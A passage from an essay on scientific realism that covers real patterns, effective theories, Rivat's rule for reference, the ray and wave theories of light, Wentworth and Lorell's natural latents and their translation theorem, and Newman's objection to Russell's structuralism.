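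A programmer could narrow the gap by storing only the five cells that are on, which takes 100 bits, and updating only the cells near them, but she would still have to work through all 400 ticks. Predicting from the glider alone fails if the glider hits something, and then we have to go back to the cells.

Ladyman warns in *Patterns All The Way Up* that the Game of Life is misleading in some ways. The grid is plainly the bottom level, whereas physicists don't know whether the world has one. Gliders also allow perfect predictions, while most patterns in science allow only approximate or probabilistic ones. Gliders show up in only one kind of data, but scientists usually accept an entity after finding it in several unrelated ways, which Ladyman calls triangulation.

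### Fluids and atoms

Wallace (2024), in *Real Patterns in Physics and Beyond*, applies the idea to a sealed box of fluid a few centimetres across. One theory treats the contents as about 10²⁴ atoms and needs 6 × 10²⁴ numbers for their positions and velocities. Another treats them as a continuous fluid and needs only a few smooth functions for quantities such as density and temperature. The atomic theory doesn't mention fluids, but it would be absurd to deny that the box contains one.

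The fluid is hard to identify with the collection of its atoms, because atoms are separate points in mostly empty space and the fluid in the second theory is continuous. Physicists also don't simply add up the atoms when they derive the equations of fluids from those of atoms. In the clearest derivations Wallace knows, the fluid corresponds to the slowest-varying part of the atoms' distribution. The identification is even harder in other cases, such as phonons, the particles physicists use to treat the vibrations of a crystal as a gas. A phonon is a pattern in how the atoms move, and no collection of atoms makes one up.

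Wallace thinks we should accept the entities in all our tested theories as real, the fluid as well as its atoms. On his criterion, a large-scale object is a pattern, and it is real if theories that include it explain and predict well. If the fluid were a convenient fiction because it is made of atoms, the atoms would be fictions too, since they are patterns in the behaviour of electrons and nuclei. Those are patterns in quantum fields, and physicists expect a deeper theory beneath the fields. Anyone who counts only the bottom level as real must therefore deny the reality of every entity in every tested theory.

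This makes ontology relative to scale. A gas has a pressure if it contains enough particles, but a few particles in a large vessel have only positions and velocities. An iron bar is a continuous solid to an engineer and a lattice of atoms to a chemist, and at a high enough temperature it is neither. Wallace usually treats patterns as patterns in the entities of a lower-level theory, whereas Ladyman and Ross think that there may be only patterns at every level. On both views, tables, gases and atoms count as real at their own scales.

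### Terms that refer within a range

Physicists call a theory effective if it is accurate within a stated range of scales or energies and they don't claim it holds beyond that. In *Effective Ontic Structural Realism*, Ladyman and Lorenzetti (2023) extend this idea to theories that scientists have replaced. Newton's theory of gravity and today's atomic theory are both wrong at some scales and right about certain features of the world at others. Ladyman and Lorenzetti say that a realist about effective theories is a realist about "real patterns".

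Rivat (2025), in *How Theoretical Terms Effectively Refer*, turns this into a rule about reference. Building on Psillos's account, he says that a theory's term refers to something if:

- people use the term for the cause of certain phenomena, and we can specify that cause within the range where the theory is accurate
- the cause fits the theory's core description of it
- that description concerns only that range.

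His main example is the atomic nucleus. Around 1910, Ernest Rutherford and his colleagues fired positively charged alpha particles at thin metal foils, and a few bounced back. Rutherford inferred that each atom has a small, heavy, charged centre. An alpha particle that heads straight for the centre stops where its energy of motion has all become electrical energy, at a distance

*d* = 2*Ze*² / 4πε₀*E*

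Here *Ze* is the charge of the nucleus, *E* is the alpha particle's initial energy and ε₀ is the electric constant. For gold and an energy of 7.7 million electronvolts, *d* is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ metres, thousands of times smaller than the atom. The nucleus had to be smaller than that, but the experiment couldn't show what was inside. On Rivat's rule, "nucleus" referred to a compact charge of at most that size. Physicists later found protons and neutrons inside it without having to conclude that Rutherford's term had referred to nothing.

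A theory's range is sometimes possible to estimate before anyone has a successor. Galileo's law says that falling bodies accelerate at a constant rate *g*. Suppose we suspect that it fails at great heights, but have never heard of Newton. We can allow for our ignorance by writing the acceleration at height *z* as

*g*(1 + *a*₁*z*/*z*₀ + *a*₂*z*²/*z*₀² + …)

where *z*₀ is the unknown height at which the law breaks down. If we then find that gravity is 0.3% weaker at 10 km, and assume that *a*₁ is about 1 in size, we get a *z*₀ of roughly 3,000 km. Newton's theory gives

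*g*/(1 + *z*/*R*)² = *g*(1 − 2*z*/*R* + 3*z*²/*R*² − …)

where *R* is the radius of the Earth, 6,371 km. So the estimate is too low by a factor of about two, which is quite good for someone who doesn't know that the Earth's radius matters. Near the ground the corrections are tiny whatever their source, so Rivat thinks we have good reason to expect what Galileo's law describes there to survive a change of theory.

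This partly provides the advance guidance that Kyle Stanford asked for. But the numbers survive better than the descriptions. Galileo thought that heaviness was a quality within the falling body, whereas Newton thought that it depended on the Earth. Rivat replies that the two descriptions belong to different ranges, and that if we leave the Earth out of the description, heaviness behaves like a property of the body. That is true of bodies near the ground. But Galileo's description also suggests that the body would still be heavy if the Earth vanished, which is false. If realists are supposed to believe in modal structure, they can't ignore this error.

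### What the rule saves

Rivat's rule easily preserves atoms and temperature, but not the ether. Interference and diffraction gave physicists good evidence about light at the scale of its wavelength, so "light wave" referred. But Maxwell's ether was also supposed to have a molecular structure whose mechanical action carried the waves, and nobody had tested a theory at such small scales. Rivat therefore rejects Psillos's claim that "ether" referred to the electromagnetic field. Phlogiston fails in a similar way, because chemists had good evidence that burning bodies exchange *something* with their surroundings, but no independent evidence that it left the body rather than entering it.

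These verdicts depend on what goes into a term's core description, which the rule doesn't determine. Psillos gets a different answer for the ether because his core description leaves out the molecular structure. Dalton thought atoms were indivisible, which chemists of his time couldn't have tested. If indivisibility belongs to the core description of "atom", Dalton's term failed to refer for the same reason "ether" did.

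The rule is more useful as advice not to trust a theory's claims about scales at which nobody has tested it, however well the theory does elsewhere. Kirchhoff's theory of diffraction was accurate well away from a wide hole, but its account of the light inside the hole was wrong. Physicists who followed this advice wouldn't have trusted that account.

### Lasting categories and changing foundations

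If entities are patterns at a scale, scientists can repeatedly revise their view of what everything consists of and still keep most of their categories for larger things. A fluid's flow depends on its atoms only through a few quantities, such as density and viscosity. Physicists have replaced classical atoms with quantum ones, and particles with excitations of fields, but engineers still use the same equations for water in a pipe. Each new theory had to give nearly the same values for those quantities, because people had already measured them.

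Temperature is an even better example, because physicists have changed their minds about what it is. Caloric theorists connected it with a fluid of heat. Later physicists identified it with the average energy of moving particles, which works for an ordinary gas but not for the electrons that carry current in copper. At room temperature, those electrons have the same average energy of motion as the particles of an ordinary gas at more than 30,000 °C. Physicists revised their account of temperature but still accepted that thermometers had been measuring something. Temperature also affects how far mercury expands, what colour hot iron glows and how fast chemicals react, and it is the same throughout a body that has reached equilibrium. In this last respect it resembles Wentworth and Lorell's natural latents, which are quantities that one can determine from each part of a system alone.

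Atoms became established through the same kind of agreement. Poincaré had thought that only relations were knowable, but he accepted atoms after Perrin's work. Ladyman quotes his reason, which was that entirely different processes gave matching counts of atoms. On the pattern view, accepting atoms is consistent with structuralism, since an atom is a stable set of relations that shows up in many places.

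The ether also passed a test of this kind. Electrical measurements that Wilhelm Weber and Rudolf Kohlrausch published in 1856 implied that waves in Maxwell's electromagnetic ether should travel within 2% of the measured speed of light. This agreement concerned the speed of the waves, which later physics kept, but it did not show what the medium was made of. Agreement between different methods therefore supports only the quantities on which they agree.

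Scientists sometimes abandon large entities too. Astronomers gave up the crystalline spheres, which were supposedly bigger than anything on Earth. People had inferred the spheres from the motions of the planets and had no other way to detect them. Unrelated kinds of evidence for an entity therefore give us much more reason to expect its category to last than its size does.

### Patterns and the describer's interests

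If a pattern is real because it is useful, its reality seems to depend on who uses it. A surfer picks out waves that a sailor on a tanker ignores. Maxwell defined a particle as a body small enough that the distances between its parts don't matter for the investigation. By that definition, a planet can be a particle to an astronomer but not to a geologist.

Ladyman answers that our purposes determine which questions we ask, but which descriptions work depends on the world. Classical mechanics can't describe an electron in an atom, whatever our purposes. The number of tectonic plates depends on how we define a plate, but geologists agree about the major ones. For Wallace, similarly, it is a mathematical fact that a few large-scale quantities in a box of atoms obey their own equations. Whether we then speak of a fluid with parts or of regions of space with densities is partly a matter of convenience.

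This seems right, but interests matter at two other points. The first is the language we use to measure a description's length. Our 24 bits were enough for the glider only because we already knew its shape and how it moves. But if two programming languages can each express any computation, the shortest description in one is longer than the shortest in the other by at most the length of a program that translates between them. This difference hardly matters for a large body of data, but for a small one it can determine whether the description saves any bits.

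The data don't determine how much accuracy to give up for a shorter description. One forecaster may want a simple rule that is right 90% of the time, while another may prefer a complicated rule that is right 99% of the time, and both rules may track real patterns. So patterns can be objective even if different describers settle on different ones. The pattern view allows categories to survive a scientific revolution, but doesn't guarantee that everyone will arrive at the same categories.

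### Rays and waves

The idea that each theory is accurate at its own scale works best when one theory turns smoothly into another, as Einstein's formula for momentum turns into Newton's at low speeds. Robert Batterman, in *The Devil in the Details* (2002), discusses limits that aren't smooth, which mathematicians call singular. One of his main examples is the relation between rays and waves of light. Rays are an especially good test of the idea because they have outlasted several theories of light. Newton thought of them as paths of particles, physicists kept them when they described light as waves in the ether and later in the electromagnetic field, and lens designers still use them.

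Suppose that two beams of light from the same source cross, and that each alone would have a brightness of 1. In ray theory, the brightness where they meet is 2. In wave theory, it is

2 + 2 cos(2πΔ/λ)

where λ is the wavelength and Δ is the difference between the distances the two beams have travelled. If wave theory turned smoothly into ray theory, this would approach 2 as the wavelength shrank towards zero. Instead it swings between 0 and 4, faster and faster, and never settles down. Nor can we write it as the ray value plus a series of ever smaller corrections in powers of λ, as we could with Galileo's law. Rivat's argument for stability relied on such a series, so it doesn't carry over directly.

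We recover the ray value by averaging. Any real detector covers a small area, and if that area contains many bright and dark bands, the average brightness is very close to 2. So ray theory is accurate about light at a coarser resolution, much as fluid theory is accurate about averages over many atoms.

Rainbows are a harder case. Sunlight that reflects once inside a raindrop concentrates at about 42 degrees from the point opposite the Sun. Ray theory predicts that light from a point source is infinitely bright at the edge of the bow. Wave theory predicts a finite brightness there, along with faint extra bows just inside the main one, which people sometimes see. If the wavelength were a thousand times shorter, the main peak would be ten times brighter and the bands a hundred times narrower, but ray theory would still be wrong at the edge.

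Batterman argues that physicists can't explain why the bands form the same pattern in drops of different sizes without referring to the edge where the rays bunch together, even though wave theory contains no rays. Gordon Belot replied in 2005 that this edge is a mathematical object definable from the wave equation, so physicists can use it without believing in rays as well as waves. Belot seems right that rays aren't an extra ingredient of the world, but this is compatible with treating them as patterns, just as a glider is a pattern on the grid and not something added to it.

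The rainbow does show that an effective theory's range can be hard to state. Ladyman says that the laws of ray optics are approximately true when the wavelength is small compared with the things the light meets. That condition isn't enough at the edge of a rainbow, where ray theory predicts an infinite peak in brightness. The theory still gives roughly the right total light for a small patch of sky around the edge, because the peak is so narrow, but it gives the wrong brightness at a single point. A realist about rays therefore has to specify how finely the brightness is measured, as well as how short the waves are.

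## The natural abstraction hypothesis and its theorem on translation

If entities are patterns at a scale, different describers could still settle on different patterns. The natural abstraction hypothesis is the claim that they mostly won't. As Wentworth stated it in 2021, it has three parts:

- Most physical systems abstract well, meaning that a summary far simpler than the system contains nearly everything about it that matters far away.
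- These summaries are the concepts that people use in everyday thought and language.
- Many kinds of mind learn and use approximately the same summaries.

One part of the natural abstraction hypothesis can be true without the others. For example, the world might abstract well even if human concepts summarized it poorly, and learners might share concepts only because they share a bias.

Wentworth and Lorell's mathematics mainly concerns the third part. *Natural Latents* starts from W.V.O. Quine's point that two models can make exactly the same predictions and have completely different internal structures. In practice, concepts seem to match much better than this suggests. Babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must have narrowed down its possible meanings before they hear it. Wentworth and Lorell ask what would guarantee such a match, including between a theory and its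 successor, as when Newtonian gravity carries over to general relativity. They answer with two conditions on probabilities, where realists have usually appealed to reference and approximate truth.

### Mediation and redundancy

Suppose we have two observables, *X*₁ and *X*₂, such as the detailed states of two separate chunks of gas. A model explains the connection between them by a latent variable Λ, a quantity that we don't observe directly. Λ is a natural latent if it meets both of these conditions:

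- Mediation: once we know Λ, *X*₁ gives us no further information about *X*₂. In symbols, P(*x*₁, *x*₂ | λ) = P(*x*₁ | λ) P(*x*₂ | λ).
- Redundancy: we can work out Λ from *X*₁ alone and also from *X*₂ alone. In symbols, Λ = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂) for some functions *f*₁ and *f*₂.

For a gas in equilibrium in a fixed container, temperature comes very close to meeting both conditions. Either condition is easy to meet alone. The exact state of every molecule in the first chunk mediates between the chunks, but nobody could work it out from the second chunk. We can find out from either chunk whether the gas is above 50 °C, but that doesn't fully explain why the chunks are alike.

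Newtonian gravity has natural latents too. Let *X*₁ be a record of Venus's motion around the Sun and *X*₂ a record of the Earth's. In Newton's theory, the strength of the Sun's pull is proportional to the cube of a planet's distance from the Sun divided by the square of its orbital period. If we measure distance as a multiple of the Earth's distance and time in years, this is 1 for the Earth and 0.723³ / 0.615² = 0.999 for Venus. An astronomer can therefore work out the strength of the Sun's pull from either record. Once she knows it, she can learn very little more about one planet's motion from the other's, since the planets pull on each other only weakly.

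### The theorem and its proof

Let *A* be a natural latent in the old theory, and let *B* be any latent in the new theory that mediates between *X*₁ and *X*₂. If both theories give the same probabilities for the observables, then *A* is a function of *B*, so anyone who knows the value of *B* can work out the value of *A*.

*Natural Latents*, an earlier post on the mathematics, compares *B* to a pipe between the two observables. Information that is present at both ends must have come through the pipe. The proof for two observables is short:

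1. By redundancy, *f*₁(*X*₁) and *f*₂(*X*₂) are always equal in the old theory, and their shared value is *A*. The new theory gives the same probabilities for the observables, so they are always equal there too.
2. Suppose that *B* has the value *b*, and let *p* be the probability, given *b*, that *A* has some particular value *a*. This happens exactly when *f*₁(*X*₁) = *a* and *f*₂(*X*₂) = *a*. Each of these has probability *p*, and they are independent because *B* mediates. So *p* = *p* × *p*.
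3. The only solutions are *p* = 0 and *p* = 1. Since the probabilities of all the possible values add up to 1, exactly one value has probability 1. So *b* determines *A*.

The proof uses only the redundancy of *A*. Mediation matters because redundancy alone allows trivial latents. A "latent" that always equals 7, for example, meets the redundancy condition and is a function of everything, but it carries no information.

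In the gravity example, any successor theory that agrees with Newton about the two planets' motions and explains the connection between them must contain enough information to recover the strength of the Sun's pull. General relativity does, because it has a quantity for the Sun's mass. But the theorem doesn't require the successor to contain a force.

The converse also holds. If *A* mediates and is a function of *every* mediator that a successor could use, *A* must be a natural latent. *X*₁ itself counts as a mediator, because once we know *X*₁, there is nothing left to learn about it from *X*₂. So *A* must be a function of *X*₁ and, by the same argument, of *X*₂, which is the redundancy condition.

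The converse is less useful for thinking about science because it relies on strange successor theories. No physicist would propose that the complete record of Venus's motion explains the Earth's. If we considered only theories that scientists might take seriously, a concept could be guaranteed to carry over without being a natural latent. So when a concept fails the test, we lose the guarantee that it will carry over, but we have no particular reason to expect it to disappear.

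### A shared bit, with and without noise

Suppose *S* is the result of a fair coin flip, and each observable consists of *S* and a separate, independent coin flip: *X*₁ = (*S*, *N*₁) and *X*₂ = (*S*, *N*₂). We can read *S* from either observable, and once we know it, only the independent flips are left. So *S* is a natural latent. A rival model might use the latent (*S*, *N*₁), or *S* together with tomorrow's weather, but *S* can be computed from either latent. A model that used *N*₁ alone would not explain why the observables agree on *S*.

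Now suppose that each observable is just a noisy copy of *S*, and that the noise flips each copy 10% of the time, independently. *S* still mediates, but redundancy fails. Someone who sees *X*₁ = 1 should be 90% confident that *S* = 1. The remaining uncertainty is

−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits,

where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin flip. So nearly half of the original uncertainty remains.

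We now lose the guarantee of translation, and rival models really do differ. In this set-up, the two copies match 82% of the time. Many other models predict exactly the same thing:

| Error rate of the first copy | Error rate of the second copy | How often the copies match |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 82% |
| 5% | 14.4% | 82% |
| 0% | 18% | 82% |

In the first model, both observables are imperfect signs of something hidden. In the last, nothing is hidden, and the second observable is a poor copy of the first. No amount of data about these two observables could decide between the models, so this is a small example of Quine's problem.

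The theorem has a version for approximate natural latents, but it doesn't help here. If mediation fails by at most ε₁ bits and redundancy by at most ε₂, the uncertainty about *A* given *B* is at most ε₁ + 2ε₂. In this case the bound is 0.94 bits, which hardly restricts a latent that contains only one bit.

If *X*₁ and *X*₂ each consist of nine noisy copies of *S* instead of one, the uncertainty that remains after seeing either group falls from 0.47 bits to about 0.005. Wentworth and Lorell recommend treating a thousand rolls of a loaded die as two observables of 500 rolls each, because 500 rolls are enough to estimate the die's bias well.

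Exact natural latents are very rare, however. When every combination of values is possible, as in the noisy example, *f*₁(*X*₁) always equals *f*₂(*X*₂) only if both are constant, and a constant can mediate only between observables that are already independent. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* therefore describes exact natural latents as "measure-zero objects" and notes that 1% noise is enough to destroy one.

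*Two classical answers to what do two variables share* connects this to older work in information theory. Aaron Wyner's measure of common information is the least that a mediator must contain, while Peter Gács and János Körner's is the most that we can read exactly from each observable. In the noisy example, the first is 0.74 bits and the second is zero. The two measures usually differ, so two observables usually don't share one definite thing. The theorem is useful for science only where the difference is small.

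### Theories that agree only approximately

The theorem assumes that both theories give exactly the same probabilities for the observables, but successive theories hardly ever do. Newton's and Einstein's theories, for example, predict different orbits for Mercury. Wentworth acknowledges that the result isn't always robust when the agreement is only approximate.

*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* gives a counterexample in which two engineers disagree about a channel that takes in a million random bits and puts out another million. One is almost certain that the output is a perfect copy of the input. The other is almost certain that the equipment is broken and the output is unrelated noise. Each gives the other's view a probability of about 1 in 2⁵⁰. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predictions is only about 50 bits, because 50 bits of evidence would persuade either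 engineer of the other's view. But the first engineer's natural latent is the whole million-bit message and the second's is empty, even though each latent meets the conditions to within about a billionth of a bit.

This is less damaging than it looks, because the engineers disagree about nearly every message, so a single transmission would settle their dispute. One reader of the post compares them to neuroscientists with rival theories of brain activity who read about a decisive experiment. It seems right that such an experiment should change their concepts. Newton's and Einstein's theories, by contrast, give nearly the same predictions for most of what astronomers see.

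The post suggests that the problem may be the measure of distance, and the proof above shows how another measure could help. Let δ be the largest difference between the probabilities that the two theories give to any event, and let η be the probability, in the old theory, that *f*₁(*X*₁) and *f*₂(*X*₂) disagree. In the new theory, they disagree with probability at most η + δ, and they are independent given *B*. Two independent quantities can match nearly all the time only if each nearly always takes one particular value. So someone who knows *B* can guess the old latent, as read from *X*₁, and be wrong with probability at most η + δ. For the two engineers, δ is almost 1, so this bound gives them no guarantee.

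For Newton's and Einstein's theories, δ depends on how precisely we measure. Their predictions for the turning of Mercury's orbit differ by 43 seconds of arc per century, or 0.43 seconds per year. If we measure one year's turning with a standard error of a minute of arc, δ is about 0.3%. If we measure a century's turning with a standard error of half a second, the predictions are 86 standard errors apart and δ is practically 1. The guarantee therefore holds within a range of precision, much as an effective theory does. It also doesn't require one theory to turn smoothly into the other, so it could apply to the ray and wave theories of light if we measure brightness coarsely enough.

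Wentworth himself avoids the problem by using a version of the theorem that doesn't mention probabilities. *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* imagines a customer who points at an unfamiliar drink and asks for "one of those". The customer and bartender are both idealised learners who look for the shortest program that reproduces their data. In this version, a natural latent is a piece of program containing everything the drinks have in common and nothing else. If both learners find one, a short program will translate each latent into the other.

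This suits scientific change in one respect, because a new theory has to account for the old theory's data. But the customer and the bartender must still have the same data, and each must have found a description of it that is close to the shortest possible. No computer can reliably find the shortest description, and scientists can't be sure they are close to it. The guarantee would be weak for an old theory with many unnecessary parts. So this version replaces agreement about predictions with other demanding assumptions.

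A third approach is to look for latents that don't depend on which theory we favour. According to *A robust natural latent over a mixed distribution is natural*, a latent that stays natural over a mixture of models, whatever their weights, is approximately natural in each model. In the post's example, several models of share prices rely on a "market conditions" latent, which no longer meets this condition once someone adds a model that picks prices at random. A scientist could use the theorem to find concepts that all the current rival theories support. But those concepts might not survive in the unconceived theories that Kyle Stanford describes, because nobody can include those theories in the mixture.

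### Dividing up the observations

Both theories must also divide their observations in the same way. Suppose someone regroups the data in the noiseless example, putting both copies of *S* into one observable and both private flips into the other. The data are the same, but the two observables are now independent, so the natural latent is empty.

In physics this assumption is often reasonable. Readings from two thermometers in different places remain two readings when theories change. The assumption is less safe in medicine, where a new theory may change what counts as one case of a disease. A review of the earlier mathematical post points out that Wentworth's work doesn't make clear how a learner should pick out the observables from a continuous stream of data.

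The customer and the bartender have this problem too. The post assumes they already agree about which parts of the scene are individual drinks, and calls this its "most egregious simplification". Given that agreement, they can sort the drinks into categories in only one way if drinks in the same category must share information and drinks in different categories must not, because this rule settles whether any two drinks go together.

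This is a strong result about categories, but its condition is very demanding. Beer and wine are both liquids that contain alcohol, so a learner who applied the rule strictly would put them in the same category. The post answers that both learners treat such general facts as background knowledge and look only at what is left. But then they need the same background knowledge, and someone who knows more about drinks may sort beer and wine differently. A reviewer adds that categories also depend on what we care about. A person who can't drink alcohol has a good reason to separate two drinks that taste nearly the same.

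Large samples make some categories easier to handle. Another post, also called *Natural Latents*, gives the example of two random groups of a thousand or more dogs. Either group is enough to estimate the general characteristics of dogs, and once we know those, we learn little more about one group from the other. So the general characteristics of dogs are approximately a natural latent. But this assumes that we have already collected only dogs, rather than a mix of dogs and wolves.

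Lastly, the theorem requires a successor theory's latents to mediate, and in quantum mechanics, one of the most important theories in the history of science, they sometimes don't. The joint state of a helium atom's two electrons is the most complete description of their spins that the theory provides. But someone who knows this state can still predict one spin measurement from the other, because the results are always opposite when both spins are measured along the same direction. This makes little difference for planets or gases, because their quantum correlations are too fragile to matter at that scale.

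### The observer's choices in coarse-graining

Temperature is the standard example of a natural latent, but describing a gas by a few large-scale quantities involves choices that the laws governing its molecules don't determine. To define the entropy of a classical gas, for instance, physicists divide its possible states into cells and count the cells that fit its large-scale description. The equations of motion don't fix the size of the cells or the choice of description. If physicists instead calculate entropy from the exact probabilities of the molecules' positions and velocities, it never increases in an isolated gas. A critic can conclude that the supposedly natural quantities depend on the observer.

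Some of these choices are harmless. Making the cells smaller adds the same amount to the entropy of every state of the gas, so the differences between states stay the same. The choice of large-scale quantities matters more, but we can use the two conditions to test it without assuming that anyone's description is right. We can propose any summary of a chunk of gas and check whether it mediates and whether we can work it out from another chunk. Temperature passes, but the number of molecules moving within a millionth of a degree of due north fails, because another chunk will have a different number.

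The critic can also point out that temperature has no single microscopic basis, since even a box of pure radiation has a temperature. This is a problem for anyone who identifies temperature with one microscopic property, but not for redundancy, which requires only that different parts of a system yield the same value. If gas and radiation are in equilibrium in the same box, we can work out the temperature from either, and that seems a good reason to think we are measuring something real.

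The observer's choices do matter, because the observer chooses the observables. With *N* atoms of helium, we can estimate the temperature from their speeds to within a fraction of about √(2/(3*N*)). For 100 atoms this is 8%, which is too rough for redundancy. A learner who only dealt with a few atoms at a time would have no use for the concept of temperature. A cubic millimetre of helium under ordinary conditions contains about 2.5 × 10¹⁶ atoms, and the error falls to about one part in 200 million. So our interests determine whether we look at a hundred atoms or a cubic millimetre, but not whether temperature is natural once we have chosen.

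### A new version of convergent realism

The hypothesis also resembles the convergent realism that Laudan attacked. Both hold that the world has a definite structure that inquirers approach, through successive theories in convergent realism and through the summaries that capable learners share in the hypothesis. Natural latents play much the same role as the "bridge laws" that the philosopher Ernest Nagel proposed in 1961 to connect an old theory's vocabulary with a new one's. Critics replied that a new theory usually yields only an approximation to the old one, and that words such as "mass" change their meaning between theories.

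This is largely fair as a description of the hypothesis. Anyone who thinks that *most* useful concepts will survive has to deal with Laudan's history, even with new mathematics. But the theorem makes a more modest claim, giving conditions under which a concept will carry over. It doesn't infer from a theory's success that its terms refer, and a concept in a very successful theory can fail the conditions. In *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, Wentworth grants that a neural network's concepts could in principle be so different from ours that no faithful translation exists, though he doesn't expect this.

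The theorem also fits the history of heat quite well. Caloric theorists believed in both temperature and a definite amount of caloric in each body. Physicists kept temperature and gave up caloric. Temperature meets the theorem's conditions, but the amount of caloric doesn't, because we can bring a gas from one state to another by routes that require different amounts of heat, so there is no single amount for different measurements to agree on.

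This judgement is made in hindsight, which Kyle Stanford would say makes it easy, but physicists of the time could have compared the routes without knowing what would replace caloric. Wentworth and Lorell say that scientists could use natural latents in this way to check whether their work is likely to survive. The check is limited by the available data, since a concept can be redundant over everything scientists have measured so far and still fail when they measure something new.

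The theorem also falls short of the hypothesis because it shows only that someone could recover the old concept from the new theory, not that the new theory's users will use it. The review of the mathematical post describes a hypothetical learner with so much computing power that it replaces "tree" with a complete list of kinds of tree. The list preserves the information, but the learner may never use the general concept. Wentworth and Lorell argue that learners will use natural latents. A natural latent is the smallest mediator, so it should suit a learner that can pass only limited information from one part of its model to another. It also contains everything that one can read from each observable separately, so it should suit a learner that can't rely on any single input. This argument is plausible, but they offer it as an intuition, without proof.

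### Translation up to relabelling

If two theories each have a natural latent over the same observables, each latent is a function of the other, so their values match one to one, as degrees Celsius match degrees Fahrenheit. The theorem guarantees only this matching. A caloric theorist and a modern physicist can agree about which bodies have the same temperature and still disagree about what temperature is.

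Nineteenth-century optics provides an example. Fresnel thought the ether in polarised light vibrates at right angles to what physicists called the plane of polarisation. James MacCullagh and Franz Neumann thought it vibrates within that plane. With suitable assumptions about the ether's density, both views gave the same brightness for reflected light. We can translate between the two views by turning the direction of vibration 90 degrees. From the theorem, both sides could have concluded that the direction was a concept worth keeping, but not which of them was right about how the ether moved.

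So the guarantee is structural, in much the same sense as Worrall's claim about Fresnel's equations. It preserves the distinctions a theory draws between cases, and with them the boundaries of some categories, but not the theory's account of what underlies those distinctions.

The matching needn't be simple, either. If a rival theory contained temperature only in encrypted form, temperature would still be a function of that theory's latent. The version with the customer and the bartender does guarantee a short translation program, though it might take an extremely long time to run.

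The theorem also applies only to things that vary. Fresnel's theory has quantities for how far the ether moves and in which direction, but none for whether the ether exists, because the theory assumes it always does. A physicist in 1830 who had this theorem and checked that the direction and strength of the vibration met its conditions would still have learned nothing about whether later theories would keep the ether.

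## Whether sameness of structure says anything

Worrall's argument and the translation theorem both support only the claim that structure survives. The importance of that claim depends on how much we learn about the world by learning its structure. According to Newman's objection, we learn almost nothing except how many things there are.

The objection comes from a dispute about Bertrand Russell's *The Analysis of Matter* (1927). Russell thought we know what our own perceptions are like but know only the structure of whatever causes them. He recommended "complete agnosticism" about everything in the physical world except its mathematical properties. In *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928), the mathematician Max Newman compared such knowledge to what one could tell a blind man about a picture.

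Newman found the view attractive, partly because Russell had a precise definition of structure. Two systems have the same structure if we can pair their members one to one, so that a relation holds between two members of the first exactly when a corresponding relation, perhaps a different one, holds between their partners in the second. For example, we can draw a dot for each person in a group and join the dots of people who know each other. The drawing has the same structure as the group, although dots and lines are nothing like people and acquaintance.

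### Any four things

On Russell's definition, a relation between two things amounts to a set of ordered pairs. Four objects form 16 ordered pairs, counting each object paired with itself. A relation can include or leave out each pair, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 relations on the four objects. Of these, 24 are complete orderings, because we can put four things in a row in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 ways. Saying that four things stand in *some* ordering relation therefore tells us only that there are four of them, since any four things do, whether they are planets or prime numbers.

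A claim about a particular relation can be informative. Suppose we learn that, in a group of four people, each knows exactly two of the others. There are six pairs of people and so 64 possible patterns of acquaintance, of which only three fit this description, so the claim could easily have been false. But if we learn only that *some* relation links each person to exactly two others, we learn nothing, because such a relation always exists. For example, we can imagine the four in a circle and let the relation hold between neighbours.

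Any collection of the right size can be given any structure. We pair the members of the structure with the things in the collection and copy the relation across. Newman took Russell to be saying that there is some relation under which the world has a certain structure *W*, and that we know nothing else about the relation. If so, Russell's claim is true of any world with enough things in it.

William Demopoulos and Michael Friedman revived the objection in 1985 in *The Concept of Structure in The Analysis of Matter*. On Russell's view, they write, "only cardinality questions are open to discovery", meaning questions about how many things there are. They use Newman's example of whether matter consists of atoms. Newman thought this was a question about structure, and he explained it with the London Underground, which "consists of atoms" in the sense that we can describe each station separately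 and then draw a map on which every station is a dot. But if any relation will do, we can find one that gives matter this sort of structure and another that doesn't, so Perrin's measurements could not have settled the question.

### Real relations and important relations

Newman expected Russell's defenders to say that only real relations count. He called a relation fictitious if its pairs have nothing in common except that someone has listed them. He answered with an example of four events named *a*, α, β and γ. Suppose a fictitious relation links *a* to each of the other three and links nothing else. The relation "has a name from a different alphabet" links exactly the same pairs, and it isn't fictitious by his definition. Newman thought we could always construct a relation like this once the events had names.

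The defender could then insist that the relation be *important*. But to judge one relation more important than another, we have to know how they differ. On Russell's view we know only which things each one relates, and both relate the same things.

Newman concluded that we must know at least one relation directly. His candidate was causal proximity, which is roughly the relation between events that happen next to each other. If we learn that the world has structure *W* with respect to this relation, we have learned a great deal. But then we know more than structure, and Newman pointed out that a critic could ask why we shouldn't know other non-structural things as well. Russell conceded the point in a letter to Newman, saying that he hadn't really meant that we know nothing but structure, and that he had always assumed some continuity in space and time between our perceptions and the rest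 of the world. Demopoulos and Friedman think Russell remained equivocal about this for the rest of his career.

### What a Ramsey sentence adds to observation

Worrall's version looks safer because he uses Ramsey sentences, which keep a theory's words for observable things. We can write a theory as

Θ(*O*₁, …, *O*ₙ; *T*₁, …, *T*ₘ)

where the *O*s are its observational terms and the *T*s are its theoretical terms. Its Ramsey sentence is

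∃*t*₁ … ∃*t*ₘ Θ(*O*₁, …, *O*ₙ; *t*₁, …, *t*ₘ)

or "there are some properties and relations *t*₁ to *t*ₘ such that …". These properties and relations have to connect with what we observe in the way the theory describes, so a large enough collection of things is no longer sufficient.

A toy version of the phlogiston theory shows how little this helps. Suppose the theory makes three claims about unobservable particles of phlogiston:

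- A thing burns if and only if it contains phlogiston.
- Anything that contains phlogiston stops burning in a sealed jar.
- No two things contain the same particle.

Suppose also that we observe only three logs, which burn but go out in a sealed jar, and two stones, which don't burn. According to the Ramsey sentence, there is some kind of unobservable thing, and some relation, such that a thing burns if and only if it bears this relation to something of that kind, and so on. This is true although there is no phlogiston, because we can pick three neutrinos in another galaxy and pair one with each log. The kind is then "one of these three neutrinos", and the relation holds only between each log and its neutrino. The Ramsey sentence would be false only if a log went on burning in a sealed jar, or if there were fewer than three unobservable things.

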